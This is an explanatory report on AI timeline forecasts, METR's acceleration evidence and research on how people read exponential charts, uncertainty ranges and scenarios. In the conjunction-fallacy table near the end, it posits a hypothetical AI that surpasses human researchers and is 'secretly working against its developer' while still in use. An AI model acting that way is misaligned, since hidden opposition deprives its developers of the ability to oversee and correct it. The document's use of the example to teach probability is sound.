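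If METR is right, the December 2025 model replaced one error with another. It forecast full coding automation later than the April 2025 model did, largely because its developers had come to expect less help from AI before that point. Less than a year later, AI seemed to be helping more than in almost any of their simulations. Lifland's and Halstead's adjustments for unknown errors would also have been in the wrong direction, since both moved their AC dates later.

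The new forecast draws on several methods, which no longer agree as closely as the three in August did:

| Method | Median date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

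The earliest date is the least convincing. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulation runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In Kokotajlo's August version, that would leave fewer than one run in 25. The remaining runs have unusual inputs, and in a typical one AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September. If the formula is wrong, these runs may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

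The evidence from Anthropic is also uncertain. 凤凰网 reported that METR's 95% interval for the acceleration was 1.5 to 2.8, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The published curve supports the 1.9 figure. Outsiders have much less evidence for the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the relevant material from the public report.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, offers another explanation. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but not faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

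Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that researchers report, which reached 12-fold in informal polls at Anthropic in October. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates AI's total help, because the researchers were comparing the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Still, asking people what they would give up seems a better way to set an uplift slider than asking them for a multiple.

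His most basic objection is to the step from a SAR to a TED-AI. In the AI Futures Model, the same research that produces a SAR eventually produces AI that outperforms experts in every field. Many people who expect slower progress think this step needs data from medicine, law or business that AI researchers can't generate themselves. METR's report covers only AI research, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. Visitors can't test the objection because the website has no setting for this kind of bottleneck.

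Not all commentators who found the report alarming accepted the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks some people are wrongly treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

### As fast as technically feasible

In August 2026 the authors clarified that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it down. Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 therefore means that he saw an even chance of an AC existing by then only under that assumption. Suppose a reader accepts his median but thinks there is a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow AI enough to push the AC past that date. The reader's probability should then be 0.7 × 50% = 35%.

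The authors had not previously settled whether their forecasts should allow for political and other non-technical delays. Their supplementary material implied that the forecasts did, but they had hardly thought about it, and some of them were assuming the opposite. The earlier medians may therefore measure slightly different things from the later ones, and from each other.

Readers can easily lose track of the condition because it appears in the text of the November update but not in its title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the same article, the authors call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments did this, 2027 would probably end without a SAR, and people who remembered only the title would count the forecast as a failure. Nobody could fairly count it as a success either, because its condition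 would not have been met.

The authors argue that a forecast without politics is more informative than one that tries to guess how much governments will intervene. Such a forecast also leaves out the part AI forecasters have found hardest. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and found that most of its technical predictions held up, while most of its political and cultural ones did not. But a student choosing a degree or an official planning a budget needs to know when AI will actually arrive. Because the model has no slider for government intervention, they have to estimate its effect themselves.

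## How people read growth charts and ranges of uncertainty

Learners use the charts on these sites mainly to read off values and judge where a trend is heading. Psychologists have tested both skills since the 1970s, and several teams ran experiments in 2020 with charts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially, as training compute does. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a controlled test of Epoch AI's or Our World in Data's AI charts, so everything below about those charts is inferred from experiments on other topics.

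### Underestimating exponential growth

People who judge exponential growth without calculating usually guess far too low. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* uses the economists Stango and Zinman's definition of this bias, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". In the classic 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an exponential series. Nine in ten gave answers below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave answers below a tenth of it.

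*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* gives a simple rule that describes these errors well. If a series grows by a factor of g at each step, people continue it as if it grew by about g to the power β, where β is typically below 0.2. Training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, so a reader with a β of 0.2 would continue it at 5^0.2 = 1.38 times a year. After five years, that reader would expect compute to be 5 times as large, when the trend gives 3,125 times. Readers of Epoch AI's trends page should do better, because the page states the yearly multiple and they can multiply it out, whereas people in the experiments had to work out the growth rate themselves.

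In that paper, a longer series didn't help. Scatter makes the task harder. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately but put noisy exponential trends too low, whether they pointed to a position or gave a number. The researchers think people sometimes mistake scattered exponential data for a quadratic curve, which also gets steeper but eventually falls far behind. The error was smaller when people saw a smooth curve instead of scattered points. Epoch AI's explorer shows hundreds of scattered models, so turning on its regression line will probably help a visitor more than adding models to the chart.

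Showing the inverse of a growing quantity can also help readers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made considerably smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones, both in graphs and in lists of numbers. Epoch AI's trends page shows AI chip performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 each year. It could instead show the price of a fixed amount of computation falling by a third each year, a trend readers might extend more accurately.

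The evidence comparing graphs with plain numbers is mixed. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) reports an online experiment, with participants from many countries, in which people underestimated future COVID-19 cases less when they saw data from earlier weeks as numbers rather than as a graph. The explorer's table view may have the same advantage. But people in the older experiments also worked from numbers and still made large errors, so a table won't remove the bias.

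The bias affects memory too. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked people in March 2020 to recall the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their answers rose almost in a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46%. Someone who has followed AI for years may likewise remember its progress as steadier than it was. A chart of past values would correct this even for a reader who never looks at the projection.

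### Linear and logarithmic axes

A logarithmic axis turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending, but they are much worse at reading the axis itself. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) describes an April 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 US residents saw a chart of American COVID-19 deaths, half with a linear axis and half with a logarithmic one. The researchers asked them in which of two periods deaths had risen more. The team's blog post, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 84% answered correctly with the linear axis and 41% with the logarithmic one. The team's regression implies 92% and 10% for a similar question about an invented disease. A score of 10% is much worse than guessing, so most people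 must have read equal heights on the logarithmic axis as equal numbers of deaths.

The linear group also made more accurate forecasts. Deaths stood at 39,014, and the researchers asked both groups to predict what the total would be a week later. The average forecast was 63,429 with the linear axis and 71,250 with the logarithmic one, while the actual total was 54,256. Both groups were about equally confident.

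Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, also tested forecasts, for one to ten days ahead. In two experiments, with 266 and 403 online workers, errors were larger with the logarithmic axis. The difference was significant only after the researchers changed their preregistered plan for handling extreme answers, because they thought it left in obvious outliers. They may be right, but the change makes the result weaker evidence. In the second experiment, skill with numbers seemed to matter more than the axis. The logarithmic axis added about 900 cases to the average error, while each extra correct answer on a ten-question numeracy test was associated with an error about 1,600 cases smaller. On both axes, most forecasts were too low.

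An experiment in Salzburg had the opposite result. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. At the slowest growth rate, an average of 31% a day, forecasts were close to the correct value with a logarithmic axis and clearly too low with a linear one. At the highest rates, forecasts were worst with a linear axis that was much taller than the data required, which made the early growth look flat. The height of a logarithmic axis made no difference.

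The good result at 31% may be partly luck. The researchers made growth slow gradually, so the lines on the logarithmic chart became less steep, and anyone who extended them in a straight line would have guessed too high. That error could have cancelled the usual tendency to guess too low. The volunteers, unlike most website visitors, had also just read an explanation of logarithmic scales.

Researchers at Vilnius University explained much of the conflict by testing different tasks on the same chart. In *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), they showed 95 students invented COVID-19 cases for three countries and asked four questions with a fixed set of answers:

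| Task | Correct, linear axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read one country's cases on a given day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Choose which of two countries a third will follow | 60% | 96% |

Students described the data better with the linear axis and predicted better with the logarithmic one. A fifth question asked them to forecast the number of cases on a later day, and the correct answer was 640. With the linear axis, language students forecast 282 cases on average and computer science students forecast 414. With the logarithmic axis, both groups forecast too many.

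This doesn't explain why Romano and colleagues found better forecasts with a linear axis, but the amount of growth might. Deaths in their experiment rose only 1.4-fold over the forecast week, and a straight line on a linear axis approximates so small a rise reasonably well. In the Salzburg experiment, cases rose at least sevenfold between day 20 and day 30. Training compute that grows fivefold each year rises 625-fold in four years, so a learner who wants to extend the trend to 2030 is probably better off with a logarithmic axis.

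Romano and colleagues recommend showing the public linear charts, at least by default. That advice suits COVID-19 deaths better than training compute, which varies too widely for a linear chart. For compute, adding labels to the logarithmic axis would probably help readers more than switching to a linear one. In the Vilnius experiment, a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 stood for about 300, but many students answered 500. On Epoch AI's chart, a model halfway between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP used about 3.2 × 10²⁴, but a reader who treats the axis as linear will say 5.5 × 10²⁴.

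The Vilnius researchers then gave the students two slides on reading the chart and a version of it with more labels and gridlines. When students were asked which period had the larger rise, correct answers with the logarithmic axis went from 42% to 73% among language students and to 96% among computer science students. Everyone got the slides, the improved chart and a second attempt together, so it's unclear which of these helped. Of the three, extra labels are the easiest to add to a website. The axis may hardly matter for a reader who only needs to spot a large change of pace. In Graphics Group @ ISU's *Do logs work during a pandemic* (2021), people looked for the odd one out among 20 small charts of exponential growth. They found it equally well on a linear or logarithmic axis when its curve differed greatly from the rest.

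Whether a chart's axis is linear or logarithmic seems to affect people's attitudes much less than their understanding. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. All three groups supported confinement about equally and expected it to end at about the same time. However, more than half of the respondents gave the maximum level of support, which left little room for a chart to raise it.

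Romano and colleagues report effects on policy views, but these are less secure than their results on understanding. None of the four policy answers differed significantly between the two groups until the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the chart. The axis had changed those other answers, so adjusting for them can create differences that the chart did not cause. This evidence suggests that changing the axis on an AI site would affect what visitors can read off the chart more than how worried they are.

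### Doubling times and growth rates

Epoch AI lets readers switch between yearly multiples, OOMs and doubling times, which could make a real difference to them. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) describe giving 459 non-STEM students at Swiss universities four versions of the same epidemic in March 2020. The epidemic began with 974 cases, and the students had to answer without a calculator.

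| Growth described as | Question | Share who underestimated growth | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 90% | 15,000 | About 1 million |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 67% | 256,000 | About 1 million |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 42% | 30 | 30 |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 21% | 30 | 30 |

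Doubling times helped with both questions, probably because they turn the problem into counting. Something that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, which is roughly a thousandfold increase. Percentages don't offer this shortcut. The experiment didn't test yearly multiples such as "5 times a year", which are easier to use than percentages, so "doubling every 5.2 months" may have a smaller advantage over the yearly multiple on the trends page. A percentage would be a poor choice for that trend because growth of 5 times a year is about 14% a month, which sounds modest.

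Changing the question from "how many" to "how long" helped even more, partly because an error in the growth rate distorts a forecast quantity much more than a forecast date. Suppose cases are growing 26% a day and will reach a million in 30 days, but a student assumes growth of 20%. The student will estimate about 230,000 cases on day 30, which is 77% too low, but will estimate a wait of 38 days for a million cases, which is only 27% too long.

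The same applies to training compute. A reader who believes it grows 4 times a year instead of 5 will expect a twentyfold increase to take 26 months instead of 22. The same reader's estimate of growth over five years will be too low by a factor of three. Timeline forecasts estimate when AI will reach a milestone, which may make them easier to think about than a projected value for 2030. They remain hard for other reasons, such as choosing the milestone.

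Schonger and Sele found that students who knew that people underestimate exponential growth still did so themselves. According to the Vilnius team's review of earlier work, Lammers and colleagues reduced this bias by having people estimate intermediate steps. A site could likewise ask visitors for their estimates for 2027, 2028 and 2029 before asking about 2030.

### Ranges, words and trust

Editors sometimes leave out ranges because they fear that readers will lose trust in the figures. The best test of this fear is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read a figure, such as an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed in Britain. Some saw only the figure, while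 others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

The researchers combined the four online experiments. The table shows the effect of each format compared with a bare number, in standard deviations:

| | Numerical range | Uncertainty stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
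| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If trust follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the range had about a 54% chance of trusting the number less than a randomly chosen person who didn't see it, where 50% would mean no effect. For people who saw the statement in words, the chance was about 65%. Readers of the BBC article noticed a range around the unemployment rate, but it didn't significantly affect their trust in the number or in the statisticians.

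Our World in Data's older warning, "albeit with some uncertainty", resembles the wording that reduced trust the most. Nobody has tested Epoch AI's question mark for speculative models, but the results suggest that showing the range beside a selected point would give readers more information and might reduce their trust less.

When the researchers wrote that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000", people thought the figure was about as certain as when the word "estimated" was left out. Our World in Data's use of two colours for reported and estimated values may work better than a single word, but many visitors could still take an "estimated" value as nearly exact.

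In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. The researchers suggest that people couldn't tell whether a range was wide without something to compare it with. Even the widest of these ranges was only about 10% either way, and people may well notice a range as wide as a factor of 31. Still, an AI site shouldn't rely on readers to notice the difference between a factor of 3 and a factor of 10. It could give them a comparison, such as saying that a model's range extends from below Llama 2-70B to above Grok 4.

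All these experiments were about present or past facts. People may react differently to a range around a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, reports that in several studies of environmental risk, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. So showing an 80% range on an AI timeline could reduce some readers' trust, but leaving it out would mislead all readers about how certain the date is.

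### Bands, cones and animated outcomes

Drawing a range on a graph can cause problems that stating it in text doesn't. The same review describes focus groups in which women looked at a line graph of how much breast screening reduces deaths. The confidence interval confused the less educated groups and lowered their trust, while the more educated groups generally wanted it included. The groups were too small to show how common each reaction is, but their responses suggest that a shaded band needs an explanation beside it.

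The best-known example of a misread band is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws ahead of a storm. The cone shows where the centre of the storm will probably go, and it widens because forecasts become less accurate further ahead. The centre leaves the cone roughly a third of the time. Many people take the cone for the area the storm will cover, so the storm seems to grow and places outside the cone seem safe.

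Readers of AI forecasts could make a similar mistake by treating the edges of an 80% band as limits, although one outcome in five should fall outside. They could also misunderstand what a band measures. For example, the narrow band around the average in the survey of AI researchers and the band around the regression line in Epoch AI's explorer don't show how widely the individual answers or models are scattered.

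The computer scientist Jessica Hullman and her colleagues have tested a different display, the hypothetical outcome plot. This animation shows possible outcomes one at a time, drawn at random from the forecast, so viewers see how often something happens. In the team's experiments, people judged how often one quantity would exceed others more accurately from these animations than from error bars. The display would suit the AI Futures Model, which already simulates many possible runs. If a site drew arrival dates for an Automated Coder from Lifland's August forecast, about one in ten would be before June 2027 and about one in ten after October 2070. A viewer who watched 20 of these dates appear would find it hard to remember the forecast as just "2030".

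### Three kinds of uncertainty in an extended line

When a chart continues a trend into the future, the past values or the fitted growth rate may be wrong, or the trend may change. An example with training compute shows how much each can matter. Suppose the compute used in today's largest run is known to within a factor of 3, and compute has been growing fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. In the last row, both figures are exactly right, but after two years growth slows to 2.5 times a year, the rate at which sales of computing power have been growing.

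| What is uncertain | Compute after five years, compared with today's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,125 times |
| Today's value | 1,040 to 9,375 times |
| The fitted growth rate | 1,024 to 7,776 times |
| Both, if the errors are independent | About 650 to 13,000 times |
| Whether the trend lasts | 391 times |

The slowdown takes compute below the whole combined range, even though the data on past models was accurate. More data on them would not have widened the range to include it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the general point that extending a trend assumes continuity and can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

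Forecasts of the time horizon show how large such changes can be. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue that horizons grow in proportion to compute, and they use OpenAI's compute projection to estimate how a slowdown would affect them. In one case, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% success arrives seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. Their model assumes that better software alone can't set off runaway progress, whereas AI 2027 expects that it will.

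So far the trend has sped up instead. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and by November 2026 it was doubling every 3.6 months. Over a year, the older rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and the newer one by 10. An uncertainty band around the older trend line would have shown how precisely METR's data determined its slope, but a reader could easily have mistaken the band for a forecast of how far progress might depart from the line.

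Error bars can understate the uncertainty even about past values, because an error bar calculated with one statistical model leaves out the doubt about which model to use. Fithian fitted other models to METR's test results and got different time horizons.

Most features of these sites show only part of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's question marks and confidence labels show uncertainty about individual past values, the interval around its regression line shows uncertainty about the fitted trend, and the three scenarios in its model-count tool show uncertainty about whether the trend will last. The AI Futures Project's 80% ranges cover more, because the forecasters also vary how progress will speed up or slow down, but the ranges leave out deliberate slowdowns by governments. A chart could show these differences by ending the shaded band at the last data point and continuing with a few separate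 lines, each labelled with what would have to happen for it to come true.

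## Whether forecasts and scenarios change what people expect of AI

In the experiments so far, giving people a date for advanced AI hardly changed what they expected, while an hour-long public event noticeably raised newcomers' estimates of the risk. The evidence comes from short texts, one lecture and older research on imagined events. None of the experiments used AI 2027, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published a study of how it affected its readers' beliefs.

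### Dates for the loss of jobs

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date in an AI forecast changes people's views. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The texts dated this "transformative AI" to 2026, 2030 or 2060. The control group received no timeline. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing their job and their support for several policies.

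The study appeared in *The Journal of Politics*. The table draws on the study's abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), and the fuller account in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the texts |
|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | Somewhat earlier at most, with no meaningful change |
| Worry about losing a job | A significant rise only in the 2060 group |
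| Concern about technological unemployment, all three texts combined | A modest rise |
| Support for a basic income, limits on automation or job retraining | No effect |

UC Merced also reports near the top of its news article that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the abstract and a later passage in the same article contradict this.

The 2060 date caused the most worry, and the researchers suggest this was because it seemed more credible than a claim that AI would replace workers within two years. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey in which only 28.4% of Swedes thought AI would ever do every kind of job as well as humans. If Americans held similar views, the 2060 text gave most of them a date that was earlier than they expected but still believable.

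Chance could also explain the pattern. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a text had to raise worry by about 0.11 standard deviations over the control group to count as significant. Three texts with the same true effect of 0.10 could easily produce estimates of 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07, of which only the first would be significant. The safest conclusion is that reading about AI and jobs raised concern a little, whatever the date. A later year in AI 2027's title might have made the story more believable, but it probably wouldn't have made readers much calmer.

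Menon and Zhang's experiment used a short text about jobs, so it is weak evidence about the effects of spending an hour on an interactive site. Its participants read a bare prediction, while AI 2027 explains how each development leads to the next and supports the story with charts and footnotes. Most visitors to AI 2027 have also chosen to read about AI, unlike people who come across the topic in a survey. Visitors' interest could make them easier to persuade, or it could mean they have already heard the arguments. The experiment also couldn't show whether its small effects lasted.

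Public expectations have probably also changed since then. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. The same three texts might have a different effect on people who start from that belief.

Even when information changes people's expectations, they may not act on it. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), employers who received information about automation in four occupations changed their beliefs but not their hiring plans. The study also found no effect on job advertisements between April and August 2025, with a confidence interval (−0.19 to +0.50 percentage points) that ruled out even a moderate one. In three earlier experiments, Zhang similarly found that making people more aware of automation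 did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2019).

### Arguments and counterarguments

Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments instead of dates. They had written a list, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with counterarguments under each entry. They then tried the arguments on about 570 Americans in four informal polls, the largest with 500 people. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and gave a second estimate. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results:

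| | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments | 7 people | 21 people | 12 people |
| Without counterarguments, main poll | 20% | 15% | 65% |

Counterarguments seem to have reversed the direction of the shift, but this result is tentative because Grace and Young compared separate rounds of the poll and the first row covers only 40 people. The upward shift in the main poll is also weak. If the people who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap at least as large as 20% versus 15% would still occur about 7% of the time. The average estimate rose by only 1.3%, which presumably means percentage points.

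The poll also included a control argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it was third worst at raising their estimates of the danger. One participant rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. A learner may therefore call a forecast convincing without changing their own to match.

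The argument from expert opinion did worst, although campaigners often rely on it. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, while participants' own estimates started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%. A commenter plausibly suggested that the example may have pulled those estimates down towards 5%. If so, an expert's number on a website could reassure readers even when the site presents it as a warning.

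The way people entered their answers made a large difference:

- **Slider:** people changed their estimates much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same number.
- **Text box:** people typed a number, and changed it much less often than people moved the slider.
- **Buttons with ranges:** people gave much lower estimates from the start, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem acceptable. They changed their answers about as often as people with a text box did, although moving from one range to another should take a bigger change of mind.

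If a website recorded visitors' forecasts with a slider before and after they read a scenario, many answers would change even if the scenario had no effect. Comparing one group's slider answers with another group's typed answers would be worse, because the two formats could produce different scatter and starting points.

### An hour at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 took about as long as going through the AI 2027 website carefully. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

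Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on surveys that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That overstates how much opinions changed. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Twenty-nine people went up and six went down. People who knew less about the subject moved more:

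| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table excludes the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts comes from just two people, but other researchers have also found that experts' beliefs are hard to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, short readings on AI safety did not significantly change participants' beliefs.

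The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. Random changes are an unlikely explanation, because they would have lowered about as many answers as they raised. Social pressure is more plausible, since the audience had just spent an hour with a speaker who argued for a high number. Forty people answered only the first survey, which could also have skewed the result if unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second one. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when people whose minds had changed might have felt they had known little before. The researchers were also the speaker and the host.

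The audience started at 50%, which was unusually high. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%, although that question did not tell people to assume unimpeded development. This audience's reaction therefore can't show how people who start at 5% would respond.

Average confidence rose along with the estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among people who had known only a little, it rose by 0.80. They had heard one speaker's case, and some objections to it, on a question that experts disagree about widely. Newcomers who spend an hour with a persuasive scenario could likewise become more confident in a number without learning how uncertain it is.

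### Imagined events

Imagining an event can make people expect it more, even without new evidence. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people just before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They were more likely to predict the victory they had imagined. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind. AI 2027 describes specific scenes, such as the theft of Agent-2 and the committee's vote, which may come to mind more easily than a future in which progress slowly stalls.

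Extra detail can have a similar effect, although it can never make a story more probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with professional forecasters at a 1982 forecasting conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

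Forecasters asked about an invasion and a suspension together gave a higher estimate than those asked about a suspension alone. The combination cannot be more likely, since every future with both events includes a suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the whole story easier to believe. Each forecaster saw only one version, much as a visitor to a scenario site sees the detailed story without a plain version beside it.

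Multiplying out the steps of a story guards against the mistake. Take five steps similar to those in AI 2027's race ending, each with a made-up 80% chance if the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | 80% | 80% |
| AI then greatly speeds up AI research | 80% | 64% |
| AI surpasses all human researchers | 80% | 51% |
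| That AI is secretly working against its developer | 80% | 41% |
| The company keeps using it | 80% | 33% |

Each step in the story is likely, but the chance that they all happen is only 33%. A reader who finds each step convincing may come away about 80% sure of the ending. A reader may also underestimate the risk by treating 33% as the chance of any disaster. An AI that never surpassed human researchers could still cause one, so the total risk would be higher than 33%.

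The Swedish survey may contain a real example of the fallacy. In it, 28.4% of respondents expected AI to do every job as well as humans, while 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. The two answers don't strictly conflict, because a superintelligence might still lack the physical skill for some jobs. Still, it is odd that more people expected the extreme outcome than the one that seems easier to reach. Popular films and stories about rogue machines may be part of the reason.

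### Stories about the reader

A recent pair of experiments compared a fixed story with one about the reader's own life. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write about how an event would affect them. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a long wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared this personal story with a fixed story by an expert and with using the system to write about something unrelated. The table shows the differences in standard deviations:

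| | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with the fixed story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the fixed story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

Writing a personal story made both risks feel closer but clearly raised policy support only for satellites. For science funding, the comparison with the fixed story is less well controlled, because that story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, not about a delayed appointment.

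As at Harvard, the effect was larger among people who knew less. In the science experiment, the personal story made the risk feel closer than the fixed one did, by 0.55 among people unfamiliar with the subject and by 0.16 among the rest.

The effect on policy views seemed to come mainly from people seeing the issue as relevant to their own lives, rather than from being absorbed in the story. AI 2027 is closer to the fixed story, since every reader follows the same executives and officials. If these results apply to it, a version that asked about the reader's job and town would make its future feel closer. That might make it more persuasive, but it would not make it more accurate. The experiments did not test whether people's forecasts changed.

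### The case for detail

Despite these effects, the AI 2027 team has a good reason to write in detail, because readers can see assumptions in a specific story that can go unstated in a vague warning. When a critic named Philip disputed how AI's benchmark results would translate into real work, Lifland replied that this was "exactly the sort of disagreement that we were aiming to draw out" (AI Futures Project).

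Suppose, for example, that another reader of the five-step story agrees with four of the 80% figures but gives only a 10% chance that automated coding would greatly speed up AI research. That reader's probability for the whole story is about 4% instead of 33%. The two readers now know that they disagree about research bottlenecks and can look for evidence on that point. If they had argued only about whether AI might soon be dangerous, they might have missed this.

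Readers get this benefit if they judge each step of the story separately. Reading it straight through leaves them more exposed to the effects that Carroll, Tversky and Kahneman found. AI 2027 has its estimates and reasoning in boxes and supplements, but it has no prompt for visitors to estimate the probability of each step. Adding one would be an easy way to help them use the detail to check the forecast.

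### Signs of influence outside experiments

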